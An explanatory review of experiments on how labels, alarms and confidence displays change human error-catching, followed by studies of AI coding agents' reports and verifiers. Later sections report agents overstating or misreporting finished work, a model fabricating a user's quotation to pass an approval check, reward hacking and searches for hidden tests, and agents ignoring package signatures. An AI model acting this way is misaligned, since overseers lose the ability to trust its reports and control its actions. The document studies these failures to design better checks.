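Before a bracket is made, someone usually reads a result that a person or program has already labelled. Whether the label helps depends on how much less carefully that person reads because of it, which experiments can measure. The experiments closest to this situation had people respond to alarms, answer medical questions, check facts or revise for an exam, and few of the participants were engineers.

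The experiments also differed in what they measured. *Stated trust* is how reliable people say a result or system is. *Amount of checking* is how long they inspect a result or how many sources they open. *Errors caught* is the share of wrong results they reject. An engineer can say they distrust an agent and still release its drawing, or spend an hour on a report without noticing a misread load. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin reviewed experiments on people using AI systems that sometimes give false answers in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026). Nearly all of these experiments recorded whether people acted on the answers, but few directly measured whether people doubted or checked them.

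### Alarms with several levels

Of the well-studied kinds of warning, graded alarms are probably the most similar to evidence labels. An ordinary alarm is either on or off. Designers usually make it very sensitive so that it misses few faults, but it then raises many false alarms, and people start to ignore it. A graded alarm, also called a likelihood alarm, has several levels, such as red for a probable fault and yellow for a possible one.

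*Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, by Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, summarises an experiment that Wiczorek and Manzey published in 2014. Sixty people ran a simulated chemical plant. They ordered chemicals, which took some mental arithmetic, while an alarm system inspected 100 containers of product. The ordinary alarm went off 68 times and was right 43% of the time. The likelihood alarm split the same 68 alerts into 16 red alarms, of which 88% were right, and 52 yellow warnings, of which 29% were right.

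Half of the participants had to decide from the alarm alone whether to repair a container. They repaired about 70% of the containers after an ordinary alarm, 99% after a red likelihood alarm and 31% after a yellow warning. The other half could click a button to inspect the container, which showed whether it needed repair. They inspected 92% of the containers after an ordinary alarm and 92% after a yellow warning, but only 37% after a red likelihood alarm.

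People trusted the likelihood alarm more than the ordinary one, and they made fewer wrong decisions with the likelihood alarm when they had no inspection button. With the button, the type of alarm made no difference to the number of wrong decisions, but people with the likelihood alarm completed more orders because they skipped many of the less useful inspections and had more time for their other task.

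Wiczorek and colleagues then tested a finer scale on 44 students, who had no inspection button. The last two columns below are calculated from the published response counts, with 30 faulty containers in every 100.

| Alarm system | Alerts, and how often they were right | Containers repaired | Unnecessary repairs | Faults missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68 red (43%) | 38 | 22 | 14 |
| Three levels | 16 red (88%), 52 yellow (29%) | 16 red, 12 yellow | 10 | 12 |
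| Four levels | 16 red (88%), 18 amber (50%), 34 yellow (18%) | 16 red, 12 amber, 1 yellow | 9 | 10 |

The green "no fault" signal counts as a level, so the three-level system has two kinds of alert. Both likelihood alarms significantly reduced unnecessary repairs. The difference in missed faults was not significant. However, with about 15 people per group, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a drop from 14 to 10. For a bracket, a missed fault is usually the more serious error, so these results are only mildly encouraging.

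Students with the four-level alarm ignored almost every yellow warning. They may have treated it as an ordinary alarm with a stricter threshold. The group later tested this idea on 60 people by adding an ordinary alarm that went off only when the four-level alarm would have shown amber or red. This stricter alarm was right 69% of the time, and everyone who used it followed it exactly. They missed significantly fewer faults than people with any other alarm, even though the stricter alarm itself missed more faults than the sensitive ones.

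An office might therefore do better to flag only the 34 most doubtful brackets than to flag 68 with several levels of doubt. But it would then knowingly leave some suspect brackets unflagged, and it could be liable if one of them failed.

These experiments differ from engineering work in important ways. Participants had a few seconds for each container, practised with feedback on their mistakes and, in the two later experiments, knew exactly how often each colour was right. An inspection took one click, while rebuilding a bracket model might take a day. In *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, by Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey, the likelihood alarm lost its advantage over the ordinary one when inspection was made more costly. That is a bad sign for engineering labels, because engineering checks are expensive.

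### Showing how confident the AI is

The alarm levels were accurate by design. An AI system's stated confidence may be inaccurate, and even when it is accurate, it helps only if people can use it.

Early work focused on wording. In 2024, Kim and colleagues found that people relied less on a language model's wrong answers when the answers began "I'm not sure, but…", and that an impersonal phrase about uncertainty was less effective (reported in Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*).

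*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger set of experiments with 301 people and three models that are now several generations old. Participants read a model's answer to an exam or trivia question and estimated the chance that it was right. The researchers calculated the model's own confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. Given one right and one wrong answer, the model's confidence was higher for the right one about 75% to 78% of the time. The estimates of people who read the model's ordinary explanations were higher for the right one only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

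The researchers then had the models write "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and people estimated higher accuracy when the wording was more confident. To simulate honest wording, the researchers kept only the cases in which the phrase happened to match the model's confidence. In those cases, people's estimates were closer to the model's true accuracy, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

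But on the exam questions, where participants also gave their own answers, those answers did not improve. Participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Most participants did not know the subject well enough to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. They also could not ask for another analysis, as an engineer who doubts a bracket result can, so honest wording might be more useful in an engineering office than it was in this experiment.

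Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at recognising wrong answers. An agent that attaches ten pages of reasoning to a result of 180 MPa may therefore gain the reader's trust without making an error easier to find.

Villavicencio and colleagues tested where to show the uncertainty. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from a language model. Half of the answers were wrong. One group saw no information about uncertainty. The other three groups saw a score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on the less certain words. Everyone could search the web and open links to check the answers.

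The shaded words made people agree with the model more often. The other two displays lowered people's confidence in their own answers without increasing agreement. People who saw a score for each step also did less outside checking, perhaps because the scores felt like a check. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

The displays differed in more than their level of detail. Each had its own graphics, and the researchers calculated word scores from the model's probabilities but asked the model to state the other scores. To reproduce how such systems normally behave, including their overconfidence, the researchers did not select answers by the quality of their uncertainty scores. The experiment therefore represents some common displays fairly well, but it can't show what well-calibrated scores would achieve.

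Changing a label's format may have little effect even when the aid is accurate. Bartlett and McCarley (2019), in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, asked people to judge whether an image contained more blue or more orange dots, with help from an aid that was right 93% of the time. Across three experiments, the aid showed the strength of its evidence as a raw value, a likelihood ratio, a confidence rating, words or a visual scale. People performed about equally well with every format, but well below what they could have achieved by optimally combining the aid's judgment with their own.

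People can also rely too little on a good aid. In *Leaving money on the table* (2025), 127 participants did a similar task and used the aid less efficiently as it became more useful. An accurate label on a sound bracket may therefore save less time than it could.

### Using confidence to decide who checks

A confidence score can be more useful for assigning work than for persuading a reader. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested both uses at Google DeepMind. Their participants checked the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by the Gemini model. An AI checker did the same task 50 times for each sentence, using web search. Its confidence was the share of valid runs that agreed with the most common verdict.

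The AI checker was right on 87.7% of the sentences, while a majority vote of human raters was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right on only 60.5% and the human majority on 71.3%. Using the human verdict for these 280 sentences and the AI's verdict for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The raters did not need to see the confidence score for this to work.

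The researchers then tested ways of helping people with the difficult sentences. They compared ten groups of about 72 raters. Each group saw different parts of the AI checker's output. The results below are for the 280 sentences.

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
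| Evidence, the AI's reasoning and its verdicts | 86% | Significantly below 61.5% |
| All of these and the AI's confidence | 84% | Significantly below 61.5% |

Quoted evidence was the only form of help that significantly improved accuracy overall. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts were even more accurate when the AI was right, but they lost that gain by following it when it was wrong. Showing a verdict with only a confidence score also led people to make more mistakes when the AI was wrong, even though every score in this set was 62% or lower. Showing a verdict alone did not significantly increase these mistakes, though the evidence for a difference between the two displays is weak.

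In another run, the researchers gave people the quoted evidence and collected enough ratings to take a majority vote. Using those votes for the 280 difficult sentences raised overall accuracy to 91.3%.

By a later round, raters working alone had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set. Quoted evidence no longer helped them on the difficult sentences, and the full output with a confidence score made them worse. Experienced engineers might gain little from an aid that helps beginners, so an office that tests a label on new staff would need to test it again once they have had some practice.

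### Source passages or an AI's explanation

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared two checking aids more directly. They showed each of 162 members of the public 15 facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. The facts included the location of a study, the technology used and the main finding. The researchers had replaced about 30% of the facts with plausible errors, such as changing a study's location from Scotland to Alberta.

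Each participant had one of three aids. The first group could open the full article, the second saw the three paragraphs that a standard search method ranked as most relevant, and the third saw an AI-written explanation of whether the answer was correct. The last two columns below are calculated from the reported accuracy and acceptance rates, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong.

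| Aid | Time per correct judgment | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 71.5% | 74% | 9% |
| Three passages | 33 seconds | 64.7% | 81% | 16% |
| AI explanation | 25 seconds | 86.5% | 40% | 2% |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly among the three groups (86%, 83% and 81%). People with explanations accepted almost everything, so they were right about nearly all the correct answers and wrong about most of the incorrect ones. Because 70% of the answers were correct, the gain on correct answers nearly offset the loss on incorrect ones. In an office where 98% of results are right, an engineer who approved everything would score 98% and catch no errors. Any test of a label should therefore report accuracy on wrong results separately.

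Stated trust was also misleading. All three groups gave their checking aid similar trust ratings, but explanations increased trust in the AI whose answers people were checking. People with explanations rated their trust in that AI at 5.4 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.1 for people with the full article.

The researchers told the explanation group that "a different AI" would check each answer and explain whether it was correct. They actually used the same model that had written the answers and instructed it to justify them, though it sometimes explained why an answer was wrong instead. Participants therefore saw something close to a false "independently verified" label. They also had no access to the article, so they could not check the explanations against it.

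For these reasons, the 40% catch rate probably overstates the harm an honest explanation would do when shown beside its source. The result for passages is more useful. People worked about a quarter faster with passages than with the full article, and nothing suggests they caught fewer errors. They caught 81% of errors, against 74% with the full article, but that difference may be due to chance, and they also wrongly rejected more correct answers.

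Passages worked best for simple facts. For lists and summaries, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with explanations, and people with passages were in between. In a bracket report, a quotation from the load specification would let a checker quickly see that the agent wrote 500 N instead of 800 N, but not that it left out a second load that appears on another page.

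### What a label does to unlabelled results

Labeling some results can change how people judge the unlabeled ones. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) reports two experiments in which a total of about 6,700 people judged real and invented news headlines. In the second experiment, people who saw no warnings were willing to share 29.8% of the false headlines. When some of the false headlines carried a warning, people were willing to share 16.1% of those but 36.2% of the false headlines without one. They apparently took the missing warning as a sign that someone had checked the story and found it true.

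Warnings therefore reduced sharing of labelled false headlines by 13.7 percentage points but increased sharing of unlabelled ones by 6.4 points. If those effects stayed the same size, warnings would reduce the overall sharing of false headlines only if they covered more than about 32% of them (6.4 ÷ 20.1), which is often more than fact-checkers can cover.

The solution was to mark some true headlines as verified too. People were then willing to share 26.9% of the unlabeled false headlines, slightly less than when no headlines had labels. A missing label now more clearly meant that nobody had checked the story.

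An office that labels some of its agents' results "error found" would risk the same effect on the unlabeled ones. It could avoid this by giving every result a status, including "nobody has checked this". However, the experiments measured belief and willingness to share, and engineers who know how their office assigns labels may be less likely to misinterpret a missing label.

People also need to know what an "unreviewed" label means. In *Caution, Preprint!*, Wingen, Berkessel and Dohle (2022) studied how credible non-scientists find preprints, which are research papers released before other scientists have reviewed them. In five studies in Germany and the United States, people who saw only the word "preprint" found the results as credible as those in a reviewed article. People rated preprints as less credible when a short note explained what peer review is and that the paper had not been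 through it.

The word "preprint" is accurate, but it helped only readers who already knew what it meant. "Unverified draft" is clearer, though a new reader might still assume that the agent had at least run a solver. "No one has checked the load, the mounting or the calculation" makes that mistake less likely. Wingen and colleagues measured only credibility, so their studies can't show whether the note would lead anyone to check more carefully.

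### When someone else has already checked

An "independently verified" label also means the reader is no longer the only person responsible. Psychologists call the tendency to put less effort into a shared task *social loafing*. Cymek (2018), in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, had people supervise an automated process alone or with a second person doing the same job. Those who shared the job checked the automation less often, which reduced the benefit of having a second checker.

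A later experiment is much closer to engineering. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) asked 42 people to search images of circuit boards for defects. Half worked alone. The other half received boards that a robot had supposedly inspected first, with the defects it had found already marked. The robot found most of the defects but missed five.

People working alone and people working after the robot both looked at almost the whole surface of each board, spent about the same time on it and said that they had tried hard. Those working alone found an average of 4.2 of the five defects that the robot missed, while those working after the robot found 3.3. The second group apparently paid less attention to what they saw, which a manager would not have noticed by monitoring inspection time.

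The human catch rate fell from 84% to 66%. At those rates, a labelled check breaks even if the first inspection catches about 53% of the defects. The robot caught much more than that, so the robot and a person together would still find more defects than a person alone. But because the second inspector's attention fell, the combined result was worse than one would predict from their separate records.

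Blind verification might prevent some of this loss, and planting a few known defects would let an office measure its own catch rate.

### Course materials with a named checker

Most of these experiments lasted a few hours at most. *Verified, not generated* (Dang and Nguyen, 2026) followed a university economics course over two years. The course had two halves, each worth 50 marks in the same final exam, and 85 students took it each year. In the second year, students received AI-generated podcasts, lists of common questions and study guides for one half only.

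A named teaching assistant compared every item with the lecture slides and readings and corrected or regenerated the faulty ones. The university labelled the materials "AI-generated and academically verified". Producing and checking a week's set took about half an hour, most of it spent on checking.

To estimate the effect, the researchers compared how marks in the two halves changed between the years. This is called a difference-in-differences design.

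| Half of the course | Average mark, year 1 | Average mark, year 2 | Students below 30 marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new materials | 35.87 | 34.26 | 6, then 16 |
| Verified AI materials in year 2 | 34.12 | 34.85 | 20, then 9 |

Marks rose by 0.73 in the half with new materials and fell by 1.61 in the other half, so the estimated benefit is 2.34 marks. The share of students below 30 marks, the boundary for an upper-second degree class, fell by 24.7 percentage points relative to what would be expected from the other half. About three-quarters of the average gain came from the lowest-scoring fifth of students.

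Much of this effect comes from a fall in marks in the half that received no new materials. If marks in both halves would otherwise have fallen equally, the materials protected students from that decline. But students may instead have moved revision time to the half with attractive new materials, which would raise one mark and lower the other without students learning more overall. Students who did well in one half also tended to do well in the other, and this tendency was stronger in the second year, which is some evidence against students simply shifting their time. The increase was not significant, though, and Dang and Nguyen accept that they can't rule this explanation out.

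The study also can't isolate the label's effect, as the researchers acknowledge, because three things changed at once. Students received extra materials, a tutor removed errors from those materials, and the label stated that a tutor had done so. Extra practice questions can improve exam marks even if nobody mentions AI, and correcting a wrong definition can help a student who never reads the label.

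Separating them would take at least five groups of students:

| Group | Extra materials | Errors corrected | "Verified" label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | – | – |
| 2 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The difference between groups 4 and 5 is the effect of an honest label, and the difference between groups 2 and 4 is the effect of the corrections. Group 3 would show what happens when people trust an unjustified label. An engineering office could include this group in a training exercise, though a university could hardly do so with students before a real exam.

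Interviews and feedback from 36 students give some idea of how they read the label. Many were suspicious of AI material at first and relaxed after seeing the teaching assistant's name. One said, "I don't trust an AI. But I do trust my GTA" (graduate teaching assistant). Another had been "half-listening, waiting for a mistake" before relaxing. A third student said they became more critical and asked deeper questions because they no longer worried about basic accuracy.

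These comments, which come from an assistant's notes rather than recordings, are evidence about trust. Nobody measured how often students checked a statement against the slides, and nobody planted errors to see who would notice. The student who stopped waiting for a mistake may have learned more from accurate materials but would have been less likely to catch an error in bad ones. That is probably a good trade-off for a first-year student, but it would not be for an engineer whose job is to find the mistake.

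Dang and Nguyen warn that a label can keep its effect after the checking behind it has become careless, for example because the amount of AI material grows faster than the time available to check it. They recommend recording what someone checked, who did it and when. The students trusted someone they knew from tutorials, so an unfamiliar name might be less persuasive.

### Which designs led people to catch more errors

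The three outcomes often moved in different directions, as the experiments that recorded more than one of them show.

| Design | Stated trust | Amount of checking | Errors caught or accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood alarm with an inspection button | Higher | Fewer inspections after red alarms | No difference in wrong decisions |
| Wording matched to the model's confidence | Closer to true accuracy | Not measured | Answers no more accurate |
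| A score for each reasoning step | Lower confidence in own answers | Less outside checking | No reliable gain in accuracy |
| AI explanation in place of the source | Higher for the AI's answers | Less time | Far fewer errors caught |
| Source passages in place of the full article | About the same | Less time | No clear change |

The stricter alarm produced the clearest improvement in errors caught. People missed fewer faults with it because they believed it. Quoted evidence also improved accuracy, at least until the raters gained experience. Sending low-confidence results to people made the whole process more accurate without changing how anyone read a label.

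In one experiment that Blanchard and colleagues review, medical students took a chatbot's diagnostic advice just as readily after reading a general warning that it "can make mistakes". Warnings that described where an AI system tended to fail worked better, improving people's ability to detect its errors in three kinds of task. The reviewers caution that there is still little evidence on these targeted warnings.

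For the bracket, a targeted warning might read "This agent often misreads loads; the specified load is on page 3". The engineer can quickly check for that likely error, whereas "82% confident" doesn't indicate what to look for. An office could test the two labels by giving its engineers 100 reports with 20 known errors and counting how many errors they catch with each label.

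## Measurements of AI agents that issue and read labels

The engineers in such a test would often read labels that an AI agent wrote. The agent's final message may report that the solver converged and the tests passed, and another agent may build on that message before a person reads it. Researchers can measure how accurate these reports are because an agent's commands usually leave a log.

### How often agents misreport their work

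Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 435 reports by coding agents with the logs of the work. In 162 of the reports (37%), they found at least one claim that the log contradicted or did not support.

They also sorted 339 faulty claims that agents admitted after a developer challenged them. Only 21 (6%) misreported the outcome of a check. In 69%, the agent overstated what its work had achieved, often after real edits and passing tests. In one case, 225 tests passed and the agent wrote "Done", but it had sent its changes to the wrong place, so the developer's request was still open. In another, the agent ran a linter (a program that checks code for errors and bad formatting) and kept only the output line "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." It then reported "All clean", although that line shows only that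 the linter ran. A later check found a formatting error.

The logs came from developers who had agreed to publish them. According to *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which used the same collection, the logs date from January to April 2026 and Claude models wrote about 95% of the responses. The 37% figure therefore mostly describes one company's older models.

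Other studies give very different rates, largely because they count different things. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with two levels of safeguards. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (Parikh, 2026) ran 14 agent set-ups through six small coding scenarios, three times each. *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026) rechecked ten fixes that agents in one system had marked as passing.

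| Source | What counts as a misreport | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A final report that clearly contradicts what the model did in a training task | 0.18% of episodes for Mythos 5.1 |
| Parikh | Claiming that tests pass without running any, not mentioning a destructive command, or saying almost nothing about edits | 0 of 18 runs for most set-ups, 2 for Claude Code, 5 for Gemini CLI |
| Yang and colleagues | Any claim that the log contradicts or does not support | 37% of reports |
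| *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* | A fix marked "PASS" that a search of the code could not confirm | 4 of 10 fixes |

An AI model's measured rate of dishonesty depends heavily on the definition of dishonesty. Anthropic's classifier for clear-cut lies flagged 0.46% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's training episodes. In a separate Anthropic test, 65.2% of the model's summaries of code work were dishonest, according to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026).

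Newer Claude models do better on both measures. The same summary test gave 4.6% for Claude Fable 5. Tang and colleagues found that inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share of developers' complaints (23% over the whole period), but the overall rate of problems fell. For example, if complaints drop from 100 to 50 and those about false reports drop from 20 to 12, the share rises from 20% to 24% even though agents make fewer false reports.

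Agents also seem to rarely skip the tests entirely in recent coding work. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), Claude Code and Codex CLI ran the test suite before their final message in all 288 steps with readable logs. Agents have a worse record in research work. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark in which coding agents produced fabricated or invalid experimental results in about 80% of the cases inspected.

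Agents' reports of failure are more reliable than their reports of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), which had agents build other agents, found nine final reports that the logs did not support, and all nine claimed that the work was complete. All 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion were consistent with the logs. An office can probably accept an agent's "not tested" labels and check only the "tested" ones. In one of the nine unsupported reports, GPT-5.6 Sol vouched for a file that differed from every version it had run. A script could catch this by comparing digital fingerprints of the tested and submitted files.

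### Who writes the record

An agent can also forge someone else's label. Anthropic monitored use by its own staff and found a case in which Fable 5.1 needed the user's explicit approval to delete a job. The model passed the check by making up a quotation from the user. Anthropic saw it get around restrictions of this kind in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, but a busy office might run thousands of completions a day.

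Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that nobody can check a claim about an agent unless it specifies the policy, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle it, and who writes those records. In Zhao's example, a firm claims that a person approves every external email. The agent's own log shows that a user clicked "confirm" for one email, but the separate server that issues permissions has no record of an approval. If that server's log is complete, this email disproves the claim. The bracket's "tool-checked" label should likewise be based on a log that the solver's computer writes and the agent cannot edit.

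A second model can compare reports with logs. Yang and colleagues built a detector in which GPT-6 Astra reads both and looks for the kinds of misreport they had catalogued. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. When they simply asked the same model whether a report contained unfaithful claims, the figures were 60% and 79%.

Those rates imply that about 20% of all the claims were unfaithful, compared with only about 3% of the claims the detector did not flag. That is a large improvement for a check that needs no new tests. However, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their own labels may contain some of the same errors as the detector's. The detector would also miss the bracket's misread load, because an agent that ran the solver with 500 N and reported 500 N has described its work faithfully.

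### Confidence scores and abstentions

A model that declines to answer is in effect labelling the question "unverified". Anthropic measured this with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions on 41 topics, which the model must either answer from memory or decline to answer. The net score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.57, about the same as its predecessor Mythos 5, but it abstained less often, so it gave more right answers and more wrong ones.

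Two models can therefore have the same net score even though one's answers are more reliable. Suppose one model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, gets 13 wrong and skips 17, while another gets 75 right and 18 wrong and skips 7. Both score 0.57, but 84% of the first model's answers are right, compared with 81% of the second's. The benchmark also doesn't test the confidence percentages that models state, so it can't show whether answers labelled "95% confident", such as one about a bracket, are right 95% of the time.

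A current model's scores for finished work can be hard to use. In *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Luna score 180 agent runs on a scale from 0 to 1. The runs came from 36 tasks, each with both successful and failed runs, and 139 of the scores fell between 0.45 and 0.55. The method ranks runs by comparing them in pairs, so its scores were not meant as probabilities. An office that saw 0.52 on one bracket analysis and 0.49 on another would still have little idea whether to release either.

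### What a passed test suite leaves out

A "tool-checked" label on code usually means that the code passed its tests. In 2025, METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, compared test results with maintainers' judgment by having Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from large open-source projects. The code passed the projects' tests 38% of the time, but none of it was ready to merge as submitted. The reviewers found missing tests and documentation, formatting errors and poor code quality.

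METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) asked four maintainers to judge 296 changes written by AI agents. Their reasons for rejecting changes included that the code did not do its main job, broke something else or was of poor quality. The maintainers accepted only 68% of a set of human-written changes that the projects had already merged. After adjusting for this strictness, METR estimated that maintainers would reject about half of the AI changes that had passed the tests. The agents dated from 2024 and 2025 and had no chance to respond to comments, so current agents working with a reviewer would probably do better.

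Tests can also cover too little of the project. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave ten models sequences of 20 requests, each building on the earlier work. The models passed the last request's own tests in 84% to 94% of sequences, but in 29% to 55%, the final program failed a test from an earlier request or from the original project. The paper finds that agents mostly test what they wrote instead of what the user asked for. A "tests passed" label should therefore state whether the agent ran the whole suite or only the newest tests.

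In coding tasks used to train several recent Claude models, Anthropic's classifier flagged attempts to find answers, reference solutions or hidden tests outside the task's own materials in roughly 20% to 28% of episodes. On a large group of coding tasks, such cheating received a reward in only 0.06% of episodes for Mythos 5.1 and 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier models.

Anthropic had more trouble with tasks that involve operating a computer's graphical interface. An audit found that about half of the training environments for these tasks either rewarded hacks or left openings for them, partly because Anthropic had tested the environments with older models that could not find the hacks. An office should expect the same problem with its own gates and retest them whenever it adopts a stronger agent.

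The evidence from ordinary coding tasks is more reassuring. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* screened 504 steps and found no case in which an agent had marked a test to be skipped, or in which the agent's version of the tests passed while the original tests failed.

### How Agent-as-a-Verifier reaches a verdict

Sun and colleagues designed Agent-as-a-Verifier to produce a certificate that lists what it checked and what it found. An ordinary program coordinates six AI roles and calculates the verdict, so none of the roles can award a pass.

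1. The program collects the task, the agent's answer, the record of its commands and the files it delivered. It fingerprints the recorded results so that later claims refer to the record and not to the agent's summary.
2. An *extractor* breaks the answer into separate claims and notes which claims depend on others. It does this before any check runs, so the results cannot influence the list.
3. A *compiler* writes the checks that each claim requires. For the final result, it sees only the task and basic information from before the work began. The agent's answer therefore cannot reduce the goal to "the provided tests pass".
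4. A *critic* looks for situations in which every check would pass but the claim would be false, or the claim would be true but a check would fail. If an objection still stands after four rounds, the claim stays unverified.
5. An *oracle* proposes a way to run each check, such as a test, a file inspection or a calculation. An *executor* runs it and saves the evidence, and a *judger* reviews whether the evidence settles the question.
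6. The program combines the results into one of five verdicts. A check that crashes, times out or fails its review never counts towards a pass.

The last column below applies the verdicts to the bracket.

| Verdict | Main condition | On the bracket |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | Every check holds on conclusive evidence, including evidence from the delivered files | A rerun with the specified load and mounting gives 180 MPa |
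| Supported | Every check holds, but some of the evidence is limited | One check relies on reading the input file instead of rerunning it |
| Partial | Some checks cannot run, and the rest hold | The load is right, but the verifier cannot inspect the wall |
| Unverified | A check fails to finish, or all the evidence comes from the agent's record | The only evidence is the agent's own solver log |
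| Refuted | A check finds a conclusive violation | The input file has 500 N where the specification has 800 N |

The "partial" verdict is especially useful because the certificate names the missing check, which tells the engineer to go and look at the wall.

### Results on 445 recorded runs

Sun and colleagues tested Agent-as-a-Verifier on 445 recorded runs from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out through a command line. Each task had five runs, and the verifier had to rank a successful one first. In 53 tasks, all five runs had succeeded or all five had failed, so the ranking made no difference. In the other 36, Agent-as-a-Verifier ranked a successful run first in 30, compared with 24 for the scoring method that used the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The scoring method's best published version, which used a different model, did so in about 28.

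The comparison may overstate Agent-as-a-Verifier's performance a little. Its verdicts can tie, and a task counts as a success if any of the runs tied for first place is good. An office that had to choose one of them might still choose a bad one. Ranking runs also doesn't show how often a "verified" run is correct, which is what the reader of a label needs to know.

One certificate showed that a benchmark's test suite was weak. The task was to write a fast program that finds a matrix's dominant eigenvalue and a corresponding eigenvector. An eigenvector is a vector that the matrix stretches without turning, and the dominant eigenvalue is the largest factor by which it does so. The agent's program used a shortcut for two-by-two matrices, and the benchmark gave it full marks. The verifier tried 4,083 inputs and found a matrix for which a rounding error in the shortcut produced a vector that failed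 the task's stated condition.

The benchmark had missed this because its two correctness tests both used the same single matrix of each size. Its speed test used 100 more of each size but didn't check the answers. Sun and colleagues call the program reward hacking, which seems a little harsh, since the agent was asked for speed and the failing matrix mixes numbers near 10²³ with numbers below 1. But the agent submitted the shortcut even after its own stress test had shown a failure of this kind.

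Agents also solved more tasks when they used the system while working: 73 of 87 Terminal-Bench tasks instead of 63, 45 of 50 cybersecurity tasks instead of 37, and 11 of 12 hard mathematics problems instead of 8. Each task ran once with the system and once without it, and the verifier made the work take about ten times as long. Some of the gain might therefore come from the extra computing time, and an agent that rechecked its own work for that long might also improve.

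### When one model fills every role

The six failures on the 36 tasks had three causes, each accounting for two failures. On two tasks, the verifier could not run the decisive checks. On two others, it rejected the only good run because it read the task too literally. In one of these, it refuted a program that imported the standard module sys, because the task mentioned only three other modules.

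In the remaining two, the verifier approved a bad run because it treated the agent's own output as the correct answer. In one, the task was to recover a damaged database, and the verifier compared the recovered contents with the agent's repaired copy.

The same model played all six roles, so the critic and the judger could share the compiler's misreading. Sun and colleagues replaced Luna with GPT-5.6 Terra, a stronger model from the same family, on some tasks where Luna had made mistakes. In one task, the agent had to find the document fifth most similar to a query. Luna accepted the agent's own faulty ranking as evidence and verified the wrong answer, while Terra returned "partial". On another run of that task, Luna rejected a correct answer because a damaged log was missing a version number. Terra found other evidence in the record that settled the point.

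The stronger model fixed errors in handling evidence, but both models misjudged what the task required when they approved the circular database check and rejected the program that imported sys. The experiment did not include a verifier from another company, and the earlier studies of correlated errors suggest that one would help only partly. The person who wrote the task could say in a few seconds whether importing sys was allowed.

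### Whether agents read the labels on what they install

Agents also receive labelled work, such as the software packages they install. In *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?*, Shan (2026) tested whether agents look at the labels, and deposited the full plan before the first trial. The study used six real research-software projects, three for supercomputing and three for quantum computing. In each trial, an agent received a copy of one project and a request to install it.

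Shan added four kinds of provenance signal to the copies: a list of the software's components, a signature on the release, a signed statement of how the release was built, and a file naming the project's official channels. In some copies, the signature or build statement came from an identity that the project did not list, as it might after an attacker hijacks a release. Three models ran in two set-ups, one of which required approval before every command. A script granted every request. Shan scored the agents' actions from the container's logs, not from the agents' own accounts.

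| What the copy contained | Trials | Opened a signal before deciding whether to install |
|---|---|---|
| No added signal | 384 | 0 |
| Component list | 192 | 1 |
| Valid release signature | 192 | 0 |
| Release signature from the wrong issuer | 192 | 1 |
| Valid build statement | 192 | 4 |
| Build statement from the wrong issuer | 192 | 0 |
| Official channels | 192 | 2 |
| All four signals, valid | 192 | 0 |
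| Conflicting project metadata | 192 | 1 |

Agents opened a signal before deciding in 9 of the 1,920 trials (0.5%). In six of these they then installed the software, and in the other three they ran out of steps or produced unreadable output first. In six other trials, they opened a signal only after running the installation. No agent ran a command to verify a signature or build statement, so a forged one worked as well as a genuine one. Adding signals had no measurable effect in the planned test (p = 0.50). The approval step did not help either, since three of the nine trials included it and six did not.

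Claude Sonnet 5 opened a signal in nine of its 360 trials (2.5%), and no other model opened any. A small model on Shan's own computer ran 1,200 of the trials and usually finished in two steps, so it barely looked at the projects. The overall rate of 0.5% therefore understates how often a better agent opens a signal, though 2.5% is still very low.

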